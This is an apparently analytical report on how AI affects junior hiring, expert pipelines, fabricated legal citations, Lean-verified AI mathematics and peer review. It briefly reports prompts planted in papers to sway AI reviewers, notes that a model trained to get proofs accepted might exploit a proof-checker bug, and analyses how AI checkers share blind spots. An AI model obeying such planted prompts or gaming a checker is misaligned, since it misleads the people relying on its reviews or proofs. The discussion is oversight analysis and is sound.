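The economist Bouke Klein Teeselink compared British firms and occupations that are more exposed to AI with those that are less exposed. In an interview (Singh 2026, *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*), he says the two groups behaved alike before ChatGPT and then diverged, with the more exposed group hiring fewer people and employing fewer juniors. The effect appeared almost entirely in high-wage industries and occupations, which include most professions. But he thinks this might be because firms don't know whom they will need in a few years and are putting off hiring. British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* reports that entry-level hires have fallen by 14–29% in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, while senior hires have risen by 5–21%. As its title suggests, remote work could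 account for some of this.

German studies have not found the American pattern. The German government cites work by its Institute for Employment Research that found no significant decline among young employees, according to heise's *Federal Government*. Vacancies have fallen more in the occupations where AI matters most, but IWH's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026) says the effect of AI cannot be separated in the data from that of a weak economy or other structural changes. German firms may also be slower to change; only 24% used generative AI in 2025. According to a Bundestag document, nearly 20% of the firms already using AI told the ifo institute that they could easily replace some graduates with less qualified staff supported by AI. Few of these firms may actually do so.

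In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment fell, but that firms adopting AI mostly reorganised tasks rather than cutting staff. *KI vernichtet Jobs?* (2026), from the Swiss business federation economiesuisse, cites a study in which firms that use AI intensively added jobs, including entry-level ones. The federation represents employers, and growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, as the rise in senior employment at the adopting firms in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study suggests.

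### Medicine, law, science and government

Lovett argues for looking at individual occupations to detect a shrinking supply of experts, since a national average can hide a collapse in one field. The payroll figures for 22- to 25-year-olds provide little evidence about the professions that matter most for checking AI-provided knowledge. American doctors usually start residency at 26 or later, and many lawyers qualify after 25. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also count lawyers among the jobs with relatively low AI exposure. Doctoral students mostly hold part-time posts, which the main analysis excludes.

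In medicine, the number of beginners depends mainly on public money and licensing. Graduates must complete a residency to become licensed doctors, even if a hospital's software reads scans well. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays for much of this training. In 1997 Congress capped the number of residents Medicare would support at most teaching hospitals, though hospitals can pay for more themselves. The national matching scheme offered about 43,000 residency posts in 2025, a record at the time, so there was no sign that AI had reduced the number of posts.

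Entry to law depends more on employers. Most American states require a law degree and a bar exam but no supervised practice, so nothing obliges firms to take on beginners. In England and Wales, aspiring solicitors need two years of qualifying work experience, so a shortage of junior posts is a direct barrier to the profession. About 93% of American law graduates of 2024 had jobs ten months after graduating, a record according to the National Association for Law Placement. But large firms had chosen many of them in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Because those firms recruit so far ahead, a change in their hiring plans would take about two years to show up in the figures.

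The number of doctoral places depends on grants and stipends. In 2025, several American universities cut admissions because they feared losing federal research money, and the National Science Foundation initially awarded 1,000 graduate fellowships, about half the previous year's number, and later added 500. These cuts were unrelated to AI, but AI may affect the jobs that lead to a doctorate. Klein Teeselink says he now has AI write all his code and only checks it, so he may no longer need a research assistant for that work. Many future doctoral students in economics learn to do research in these jobs.

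Political decisions can obscure any effect of AI on government jobs. In January 2025, the US president froze most federal civilian hiring, and the next month he abolished the Presidential Management Fellows Program, which had brought people with advanced degrees into the civil service. A later fall in the number of junior federal analysts would therefore be poor evidence about AI. For education, health and public administration together, the two American data sources show opposite trends. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell 7 points relative to the least exposed jobs in the payroll data but rose 25 points in the national survey, though a change in how the survey weights its answers may account for about half of that gain.

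### What juniors do in the posts that remain

Juniors could lose training even if the number of posts stays the same, as Beane's surgical trainees did. Job advertisements give some idea of whether this is happening in offices. Hosseini and Lichtinger used a language model to match advertisements to a standard list of tasks. After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in advertisements for junior posts at firms that had adopted AI, but not in those firms' advertisements for senior posts.

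Catrinescu proposed testing whether the tasks listed in junior job advertisements had become more senior, and Hosseini and Lichtinger found no measurable shift of that kind. Their data end in 2025, and an advertisement is only a rough guide to what a recruit ends up doing, but so far juniors at these firms seem to have lost tasks without gaining harder ones.

Juniors may gain the task of reviewing what AI produces. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior software practitioners in March and April 2026 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026). One called generative AI "a genius junior engineer" that needs constant validation. Another said that AI now writes 22% of the production code at a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines. A junior who reviews such code may have to judge a program they could not have written. Bosch and colleagues include the ability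 to sustain a skilled workforce among the eight things an organisation should assess before it gives AI more authority. However, their interviewees had from about 10 to over 40 years' experience, so they learned to program before AI could do it for them. They can describe the problem, but their accounts are weak evidence of how much a beginner learns from reviewing.

Klein Teeselink expects demand for such checking to grow, because people who cannot program are now producing code that somebody has to check. But he thinks the work needs a software engineer's expertise, so the added demand would not help beginners much unless employers also taught them to check code.

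### When a shortage of seniors could appear

None of these figures can yet show a shortage of experienced checkers. Suppose careers last 40 years, and a profession takes in the same number of people every year until 2023, when intake drops by a fifth and stays there. By 2026, the profession is only 1.5% smaller, and the number of people with at least ten years' experience has not changed. The first smaller cohort reaches ten years in 2033. The number of experienced people is down by about 7% in 2043 and by the full fifth in 2063.

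The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks the payroll data by age and exposure to AI, so it could give an early indication of whether the missing beginners later enter the professions by another route. People who were 22 to 25 in 2023 will be 31 to 34 in 2032. In June 2026, employment of 31- to 34-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was within about a point of keeping pace with that in the least exposed jobs. A clear gap in that age group around 2032, spreading to people in their late thirties a few years later, would mean that the missing beginners had not entered by another route.

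A smaller cohort would mean a shortage of senior staff only if employers still wanted as many of them, and in Catrinescu's model they need fewer. To identify a shortage, researchers would therefore also need to see pay for experienced staff rising faster than pay for other workers, or senior vacancies staying open longer. This evidence would take even longer to appear in medicine, because an American who starts medical school in 2026 will not finish training as a radiologist until about 2035.

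## Court records of false AI citations and who caught them

Court records show some of the AI errors that get past the people who should catch them, because most legal filings are public and judges often write a decision when they find that a brief cites a nonexistent case. Employment records can't show how many such errors there are.

A legal brief cites earlier decisions that the lawyer says support the client. Several people can check a citation before it affects a ruling. The drafter, often a junior lawyer, and the supervising lawyer who signs the brief can both look it up. The opposing lawyers read the brief next, followed by the judge's law clerks, who in the United States are often recent graduates, and finally the judge. The opposing lawyers have an unusually strong reason to look for mistakes because finding one helps their client, whereas nobody reads a radiologist's report with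 that motive unless a patient sues.

### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known case began when a passenger, Roberto Mata, sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury. One of his lawyers did the research with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed the brief without reading the cases it cited. Avianca's lawyers could not find several of those cases and told the court. When the judge asked for copies, Mata's lawyers filed opinions that ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel reasoned that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), and in June 2023 he fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

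### The count and its limits

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept a database of court decisions involving AI-invented material since April 2025. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on material an AI system had invented. An opponent's allegation isn't enough, although he makes some exceptions where a court discussed suspected AI use without confirming it. He does not try to count all fake citations or all uses of AI in court. About two-thirds of the cases are American, partly because American court records are easier to get.

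The database lists 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. Vladimir Gubailovsky's report in TechInsider supports this explanation. It describes a Stanford study in which the newest models almost never invented references.

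The fall may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. The November figures include about 1,400 cases from before April 2026, but OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) gave the total as just over 1,200 at the start of that April. He therefore seems to have added up to 200 of these cases later, while the fall from the first quarter to the third is only 86.

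The count also depends on how many filings contain legal arguments written by AI, how often those arguments are wrong, how often someone notices, and how often a judge then writes about it. Researchers have only rough estimates of how many filings contain AI writing. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that over a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties show signs of AI use, excluding debt collection cases. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports that about one in five complaints filed without a lawyer in American federal courts contains AI-generated text. Both figures rely on software that detects AI writing, but Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a test in which paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%.

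If the number of AI-assisted filings doubled between the first and third quarters, recorded errors per filing would have fallen by about 60%. But the number of recorded errors would also fall if AI systems switched from inventing cases to misdescribing real ones, and fewer people noticed.

Many of the people in the database do not check sources professionally. Of the AI users in 50 entries dated 4 to 17 November 2025, 29 were representing themselves, 19 were lawyers, one was an expert witness and one was a judge.

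### Two briefs that failed

On 22 January 2026, lawyers in a Delaware dispute over legal fees filed a brief that one of them, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, had revised with an AI search tool. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that this lawyer left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then signed and filed the brief without checking them himself. Five days later, the opposing lawyers told the court that the brief contained invented quotations and false statements of law.

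The correction, filed the next day, removed quotation marks but kept the false statements. For example, the brief still cited a 2002 decision for the idea that company fiduciaries almost always share their company's financial interests. The judge, Will (2026), points out in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that this idea appears nowhere in the 2002 decision, which is about spending company money on oneself. The opposing lawyers had to write to the court again.

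In November, Will ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500. She did not penalize the firm because its policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. The lawyer had taken several courses on the subject and led training at the firm. As with Qazi's physicians, training did not prevent the error, though one case can't show whether training makes such errors less common.

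Opposing lawyers don't always catch every error. In one case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places where a motion misused a real decision, relied on one from the wrong jurisdiction or misquoted its source. The court began drafting an order demanding an explanation, then waited to see whether the other side would also use false citations. The opposing lawyers did not, but they flagged only one of the eight problems, a quotation that did not appear in the cited opinion. They may have noticed more and chosen not to mention them. If the judge had relied on their response alone, most of the errors might have gone unrecorded.

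### Errors in the courts' own orders

In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI errors. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals had let a shareholder suit against the drug company CorMedix go ahead. The company's lawyers wrote to him that his opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained quotations that did not appear in the decisions he cited. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate had blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools. His order named people who were not parties to the case, and the state's lawyers asked him to clarify it.

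That October, the judges told Senator Charles Grassley in letters that an intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity. Both chambers issued the drafts before finishing their usual review. The errors came from staff who normally protect judges from them, and lawyers for the losing side found them.

Errors can also enter through a proposed order, a ruling that one side's lawyer drafts for the judge to sign. In a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed one that relied on nonexistent cases. The wife discovered the problem and raised it on appeal, and the appeals court vacated the order in June 2025. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) describes the order as apparently the first known ruling in favour of someone who had relied on fake AI citations. If the wife had been unable to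 afford an appeal, it would probably have stood.

### Why a fake case is easy to catch

Finding a fake case takes almost no legal skill, but other errors take more.

| Error in the brief | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | Searching a legal database |
| The case exists but the quotation does not | Searching the text of the decision |
| The case exists but decided something else | Reading the decision and understanding it |
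| The case supports the point, but a more important case goes the other way | Researching the question again, with knowledge of the field |

Software can do the first two searches, and Charlotin has built a tool that checks references automatically. The third row describes what the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) found in a motion about evidence. The motion cited a real decision to show that the court has broad discretion over disclosure disputes, but that decision concerned a request to dismiss a case, not disclosure. A lawyer who only confirmed that the decision existed would have missed the error.

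Errors that are harder to catch seem to be getting more common. In February 2026, a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which AI legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers 17–33% of the time, even though they retrieve real documents. Newer tools may do better.

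The database contains few cases in which misreading was the only error. Of the same 50 entries from November 2025, 39 involved a fabricated source. Misrepresented law appeared in 20, but 18 of those filings also contained something invented, and the other two recorded only misrepresented decisions. AI systems may make several kinds of error at once, but judges and opposing lawyers probably also read the real cases closely only after a fake one has made them suspicious. A misreading in an otherwise clean brief can look like ordinary advocacy, and a judge can reject the argument without asking whether an AI system wrote it.

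This makes the database weak evidence that lawyers are losing skill. Looking up the cases in *Mata* would have shown that they did not exist, and the Delaware lawyer could have opened the real decisions he cited. The lawyers who signed those briefs did not check before filing, which looks more like automation bias or haste than deskilling. If lawyers are getting worse at recognising a misread precedent, the evidence would mostly be in briefs that nobody has questioned.

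### Who has the duty to check

Courts have mostly applied an existing rule. Under Rule 11 of the American federal rules, and its Delaware equivalent, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its claims are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. Will held that this duty is "nondelegable", so a lawyer cannot meet it by relying on a paralegal or an AI program. The firm is normally responsible too.

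Under the American Bar Association's July 2024 ethics opinion, lawyers may use generative AI but should verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. In Ontario, a tribunal ordered a lawyer who had used fabricated citations to pay $31,150 in costs to the profession's regulator, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

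Some courts have added their own rules. Florida now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. In December 2025, a tracker kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray had 224 entries for rules requiring disclosure or verification of AI use and only six for rules prohibiting it. But a certificate does little good if the person signing it hasn't checked the citations. Charlotin lists an Indiana plaintiff who got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", but the index contained more invented material.

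Penalties vary widely. OPB reports that a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. But in August 2026, a federal judge in Delaware (Choe-Groves, 2026) only warned a lawyer who had filed AI-drafted arguments without proper review.

### What junior legal work teaches

Most beginners at large law firms now use AI at work. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates, who are law students working temporarily at firms, said they did, up from 80% a year earlier. Some law schools, including Berkeley, bar AI for most coursework.

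Experiments with law students have mainly measured how AI affects the work itself. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 students complete six legal tasks, with or without AI. Both AI tools made the students considerably more productive. The general reasoning model also introduced some invented material. The tool that drew on legal sources led to about as many such errors as working without AI. The students did not take a later test without AI, so the trial does not show whether they learned more or less.

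The case for keeping research as junior work is that a junior looking for one useful precedent reads many that don't apply. Working out why each fails teaches the junior to separate what a court decided from what it merely mentioned, and to see which facts mattered. The third and fourth rows of the table require this skill. A partner then corrects the junior's memo. Even document review, sorting through thousands of emails and contracts for evidence, may teach juniors how facts appear in raw records, which could help them notice when a summary leaves something out.

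The reply is that much of this work was drudgery, which firms gave to juniors because clients would pay for it. A 2015 American case, *Lola v. Skadden*, supports this view of document review. David Lola, a lawyer on a temporary contract, sued for overtime, saying that he had spent fifteen months looking for set search terms and sorting documents into predetermined categories. Lawyers practising law have no right to overtime, so he argued that this wasn't legal practice. The appeals court let his suit continue, reasoning that someone who does only what a machine could do is not practising law. But the court took his account as true at that stage, and it was ruling on pay, not on what the work had taught him.

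The reply is much weaker for legal research, because lawyers also read cases to check an AI system's account of them. In Ide's model, automation causes no loss of knowledge if machines take over only work from which people learn nothing. Software that sorts documents may come close to meeting that condition, but generative AI also finds the precedents and writes the memo.

Checking AI-written briefs could replace some of the lost practice if juniors have to read each cited decision and explain whether it supports the argument. Confirming only that the citations exist would teach them very little. To find out which kind of practice its juniors are getting, a firm could give them a brief that cites only real cases but misdescribes a few. It could then compare the number of errors they find with the number found by juniors who did their research without AI.

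## Mathematics and science: what machines can check and what is left to people

Software can detect that a cited legal case does not exist, but a person still has to read the real ones. In mathematics, software can check a whole argument, including one that an AI system wrote. The strongest objection to worrying about whether people can still check AI's work is that machines will do the checking too, and mathematics is the best support for that objection.

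### How a proof checker works

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already accepted. On paper, someone can prove that two even numbers always add up to an even number by writing 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). A proof checker also needs the definition of an even number and the rule for taking the 2 outside the brackets. If the proof misapplies that rule, the program rejects it.

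Most mathematicians who use a proof checker choose Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. Only a small part of it, the kernel, decides whether a proof is valid, so users don't have to trust the rest. As de Moura notes in *Lean* (2026), people can also export a proof and check it with another program. This precaution is useful because Lean has had at least one bug that could let an invalid proof through, and an AI system trained to get proofs accepted might find another.

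The proof-checking software Lean accepts a valid proof whether a professor or an unreliable AI system wrote it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on. Lean's users have built a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

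Until recently, translating proofs into such a language took so much work that most mathematicians didn't do it. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to 500,000 lines. In 2026, AI systems began to do this translation.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took experts months to verify. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its model Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

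The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a five-year, £1 million grant to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In a post on his blog, Xena's *FLT* (2026), he reports that he compiled the code for Anthropic's formal proof of it and confirmed that it checks out. He adds that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from this, because he was already 99.9% sure of the proof and most number theorists were entirely sure. He finds it exciting because the same methods could check new research, and older papers that rely on results "known to the experts" but never fully written down.

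The second large project of 2026 did find mistakes. It formalized the proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete. Groups describe symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same, and all finite groups are built from finite simple groups. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, in some 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a formal version of 43.1 million lines. Most of the errors they found in the published work were minor, but 34 of the formal version's departures from it were noteworthy.

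The most serious error was in a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, used a different argument to avoid the flaw. Human experts had relied on a faulty argument in one of the best-known proofs in mathematics, and a machine check exposed it.

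Individual mathematicians can use these methods too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) links to instructions that anyone who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. In his introduction to the post, Buzzard suspects he would not have believed this in 2024.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it.

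About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. A proof checker rejects errors like a wrong sign. The number of withdrawals is a poor measure of how many other errors remain, because people cannot read 722 papers in one day.

Lean code does not guarantee that a paper is right either. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard looks at 290 of OpenAI's theorems that come with code. In about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question about commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the main result, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper's title could still think it did.

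A formal proof can also be correct while the written proof that accompanies it is wrong, because the two may take different steps. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue this in a paper on an AI-written formal proof about the equations of fluid flow.

### What the checker leaves to mathematicians

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to decide whether that statement means what the mathematician intended. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but uses "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers". In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

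People would discover that mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the statement mistakenly required *a* to be a positive whole number smaller than 1, no number would qualify, so the statement would be true but empty, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

Someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean can usually spot such slips quickly in a short statement. But some statements are long because Lean's shared library lacks the definitions they need. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, relies on over 10,000 lines of code that are not in the library. The statement that Axiom proved depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in November 2026 Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the 26 exceptional groups.

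Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom proved it. If a definition had accidentally left a real group off the list, the claim that the list is complete would be false and could not be proved. This reasoning is good, but it would not catch a definition that was too loose and let extra groups onto the list, since that would only make the claim easier to prove.

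Reading 5,600 lines is far less work than reading 43.1 million, so the objection largely succeeds for the correctness of proofs. Mathematicians need far fewer hours to check each result, and a person who could never have found the proof may be able to check the statement. This is Osano's bounded check on a much larger scale.

A proof checker cannot determine which results matter. For example, a problem called 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Suppose someone proved that a method could solve it in a number of steps that grows as the list's length to the power 1.999 instead of 2. On a list of a billion numbers, that would save only about 2% of the steps. The result would still be important, because computer scientists have used the assumption that no such method exists to argue that many other problems are hard. Recognizing this requires knowledge of the field that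 the proof does not contain.

Long formal proofs are also hard for people to learn from. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), mathematicians working with Axiom's system add an explanation for other academics to its formal proofs.

Buzzard also promised his funders a document that would help people explore the modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He doubts that Anthropic will write one, and Anthropic's code follows an older proof. Its 13 million lines can make a mathematician certain that the theorem is true without helping them understand why.

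People disagree about how fast to formalize the rest of mathematics. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a coordinated effort but warns that doing it badly would at best waste resources and more likely cause lasting damage. Later proofs rest on shared definitions, so many of them could depend on a wrong one before anybody read it.

Nobody has measured how this affects the training of mathematicians. Young researchers who no longer check proofs line by line may get worse at finding gaps, though they would also need that skill less. But people learn what a definition ought to capture partly by working through proofs that use it. If AI did all that work, the next generation might find it harder to read the 5,600 lines that Lean leaves to them.

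### Empirical science has no kernel

In most sciences, the truth of a claim depends on what happened in a laboratory, a hospital or a field. Software can rerun an analysis, confirm that cited papers exist and check whether a table's numbers are consistent. It cannot determine from the manuscript whether the patients existed, whether the instrument worked or whether the researchers dropped a group with inconvenient results. For most of what software cannot check, scientists rely on peer review, in which other researchers read a paper before a journal or conference accepts it.

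Reviewers have more to read than they used to. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, report that submissions to the main track of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. The 2025 conference needed more than 20,000 reviewers. Interest in AI research grew enormously in those years, so AI writing tools explain at most part of the increase, and submissions in other sciences may have grown less. Zong and Zhang expect AI to add to the load, because it reduces the work of producing a plausible paper faster than the work of checking one. It also makes good prose and tidy figures easy to produce, so reviewers can no longer treat them as a sign of care.

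Some peer reviewers have AI write their reviews. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that chatbots had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text of reviews at several AI conferences. In November 2025, Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, classified about 21% of the reviews for the AI conference ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and AI researchers probably use chatbots more than most scientists do.

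Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that prompts written for AI reviewers have ended up in published papers. A human reviewer would ignore such a prompt or reject the paper because of it. But a prompt that works on one AI system may affect every review written with that system.

Invented references are easier to deal with. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 made up 28.6% of the medical references it supplied for systematic reviews. The Stanford study of court filings suggested that the newest models almost never do this. Software can check for the remaining invented references by looking them up. Establishing how a bad reference got into a text is harder. Retraction Watch reports that an AI expert in Sweden faced allegations that her recent book contained references invented by AI.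 She denied this and said she had made ordinary editing mistakes, and the national committee on research misconduct dismissed the case.

Other problems get published even though any reader could spot them. In *Application of an artificial-intelligence–based transesophageal echocardiography simulation system in residency training*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 60 anaesthesiology residents in China to learn a type of heart ultrasound with or without an AI-based simulator. The article, published on 25 May 2026, reports that the simulator group averaged 84.3 out of 100 on a test of reading images and the other group averaged 78.1. The note under the table of these results includes the sentence "Replace numbers with your real data before submission."

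The medical article was published with an instruction to replace the numbers still in the text, and it does not explain why. The instruction does not show that the numbers are invented or that an AI system wrote any of the text.

Software could easily flag that sentence. Noticing a less obvious problem in the same article takes some knowledge of how trials work. The simulator group took its practical test on a simulator and the other group took its test on video-based tasks, so their practical scores are hard to compare, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Somebody would have to see the hospital's records to find out whether the printed scores match the residents' real scores.

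Errors that reviewers miss can spread through citations. In May 2025, a Springer Nature journal published a study claiming that ChatGPT has "large positive" effects on students' performance. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports that other authors had cited the study hundreds of times before the publisher retracted it as unreliable.

### When one AI system checks another

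If reviewers are overloaded, a second AI system could check the first one's output. How well this works depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes.

Suppose an AI system gives wrong answers 5% of the time, and a second system that checks it misses 10% of errors. If the misses have nothing to do with each other, 0.5% of all answers are wrong and slip through. Now suppose that half of the first system's errors are blind spots that both systems share. Those errors, 2.5% of all answers, all get through. The checker also misses a tenth of the other 2.5%, which adds 0.25%, so 2.75% of answers are wrong and slip through. In general:

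errors that slip through = 5% × [s + (1 − s) × 10%]

Here s is the share of the first system's errors that are shared blind spots.

| Errors that are shared blind spots | Wrong answers that slip through |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.95% |
| 50% | 2.75% |
| All | 5% |

Even with half the errors shared, the second system nearly halves the number of wrong answers, and it may do so very cheaply. But adding a third system with the same blind spots only reduces the rate from 2.75% to about 2.5%, and adding more such systems would not lower it further. If the third checker were instead a person who misses half of all errors, but independently of the machines, the rate would fall from 2.75% to about 1.4%. That person is a much worse checker than the third system by the usual measure, yet would catch six times as many of the remaining errors.

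In this example, a company could also overestimate its checker. If it tested the second system only on planted errors outside the shared blind spots, it would measure a miss rate of 10%, but the miss rate on the first system's real errors would be 55%.

Real AI systems share many errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked at random among three wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The models are now old, and the 60% cannot be used as s in the formula, because a system reviewing an answer may reject it even if it would have given the same answer itself. Still,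 the finding is evidence against assuming that a checker is independent because it comes from another company.

Liu, Li and colleagues explain why the problem is hard to remove. One common method is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. This catches random slips, but if the model learned something false from its training data, most of its answers will repeat it. They also cite 2024 research in which models often did worse when they tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Catalini and colleagues call AI checks of AI a tempting shortcut that creates false confidence, though they argue this from theory and do not measure it.

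Evidence is mixed on how well AI finds mistakes in scientific papers. Zong and Zhang note that AI feedback can overlap with useful comments from human reviewers, but automated systems still miss many serious errors. One study they cite, by Son and colleagues (2025), gave AI systems published papers with errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction, and the best system found 21% of the errors. Current models that prove theorems would probably do much better, so that figure is a poor guide to what an AI reviewer could find in late 2026.

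Using one AI system to check another works best when something outside both systems can test the answer. The second system can run the code or submit the proof to Lean, and then it hardly matters whether it shares the first system's blind spots. AI checks can also help without such a test, as warnings from other AI models helped the physicians in Qazi's study. The risk of missing an error is greatest when two systems agree about a fact that neither can test.

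### Accountability and independence

Zong and Zhang argue that people will have to stay involved even if AI becomes much better at checking. Scientific claims enter a shared record. People and institutions have to take responsibility for that record, so they must be able to understand and contest the evidence.

Responsibility alone is a weak reason to keep human checkers. The Delaware lawyer was responsible for his brief and did not check it. A journal could also accept responsibility for its papers, let an AI system review them and pay for any harm, as an insurer pays for accidents it did not cause. The need to contest evidence is a stronger reason. When a patient, a rival laboratory or a court disputes an AI system's conclusion, whoever settles the dispute needs grounds that don't come from the same system. A different proof checker can provide those grounds in mathematics, but medicine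 usually requires an expert.

The argument from independence is that people make different mistakes from machines, so they can catch errors that AI systems share. The reply is that human experts also share blind spots. They learn from the same textbooks and trust the same famous papers, which is how the faulty proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem could survive in the literature.

This reply is correct, but it supports using both kinds of checker. The machine check in group theory was valuable because its errors were unrelated to the human experts' errors. Human checks of AI are valuable for the same reason, provided that people reach their own view. In the numerical example, a person who misses half of all errors lowers the rate from 2.75% to about 1.4%. If that person learned the subject from the same AI systems and shares their blind spots, the rate falls only to about 2.6%. The person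 would score the same on a test of ordinary errors in either case. A profession that relies on AI could therefore lose most of the value of its human checks while its members still appeared competent.

### A shared record of who checked what

Researchers already do a lot of checking that nobody else sees. They work through a key step of a proof before using it, run the published code, or notice in a reading group that a comparison is unfair. Zong and Zhang propose collecting these checks in a Community Verification Layer, a public record shared by journals, conferences and research tools. Each entry would specify the exact claim checked and the version of the paper.

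Each check would also carry a level, meant to stop fifty quick endorsements from outweighing one careful audit. At the lowest level, a reader notes only that the paper is relevant to some topic. At higher levels, a reader summarises its claims, checks one step or citation, audits a whole method, or runs the code. The top levels are redoing the analysis with the same data, repeating the study with new data, and using the result successfully. In the heart-ultrasound trial, someone who noticed the sentence under the table could file a check of that one component. Redoing the analysis would require the residents' individual scores, and repeating the study would require new residents.

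Contributors would record their own judgement before seeing anyone else's. Zong and Zhang cite experiments from other fields in which people who saw others' ratings changed their own, so opinions became less varied without becoming more accurate. Contributors would also have to disclose significant use of AI. They could use a pseudonym in public, but the organisation running the record would know who they were. Other researchers could cite their checks like publications.

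The record would also suggest what to check next. Zong and Zhang give a score for matching a person to a claim at a given level of checking:

priority ∝ (fit × uncertainty × value × neglect × independence × gain) ÷ cost

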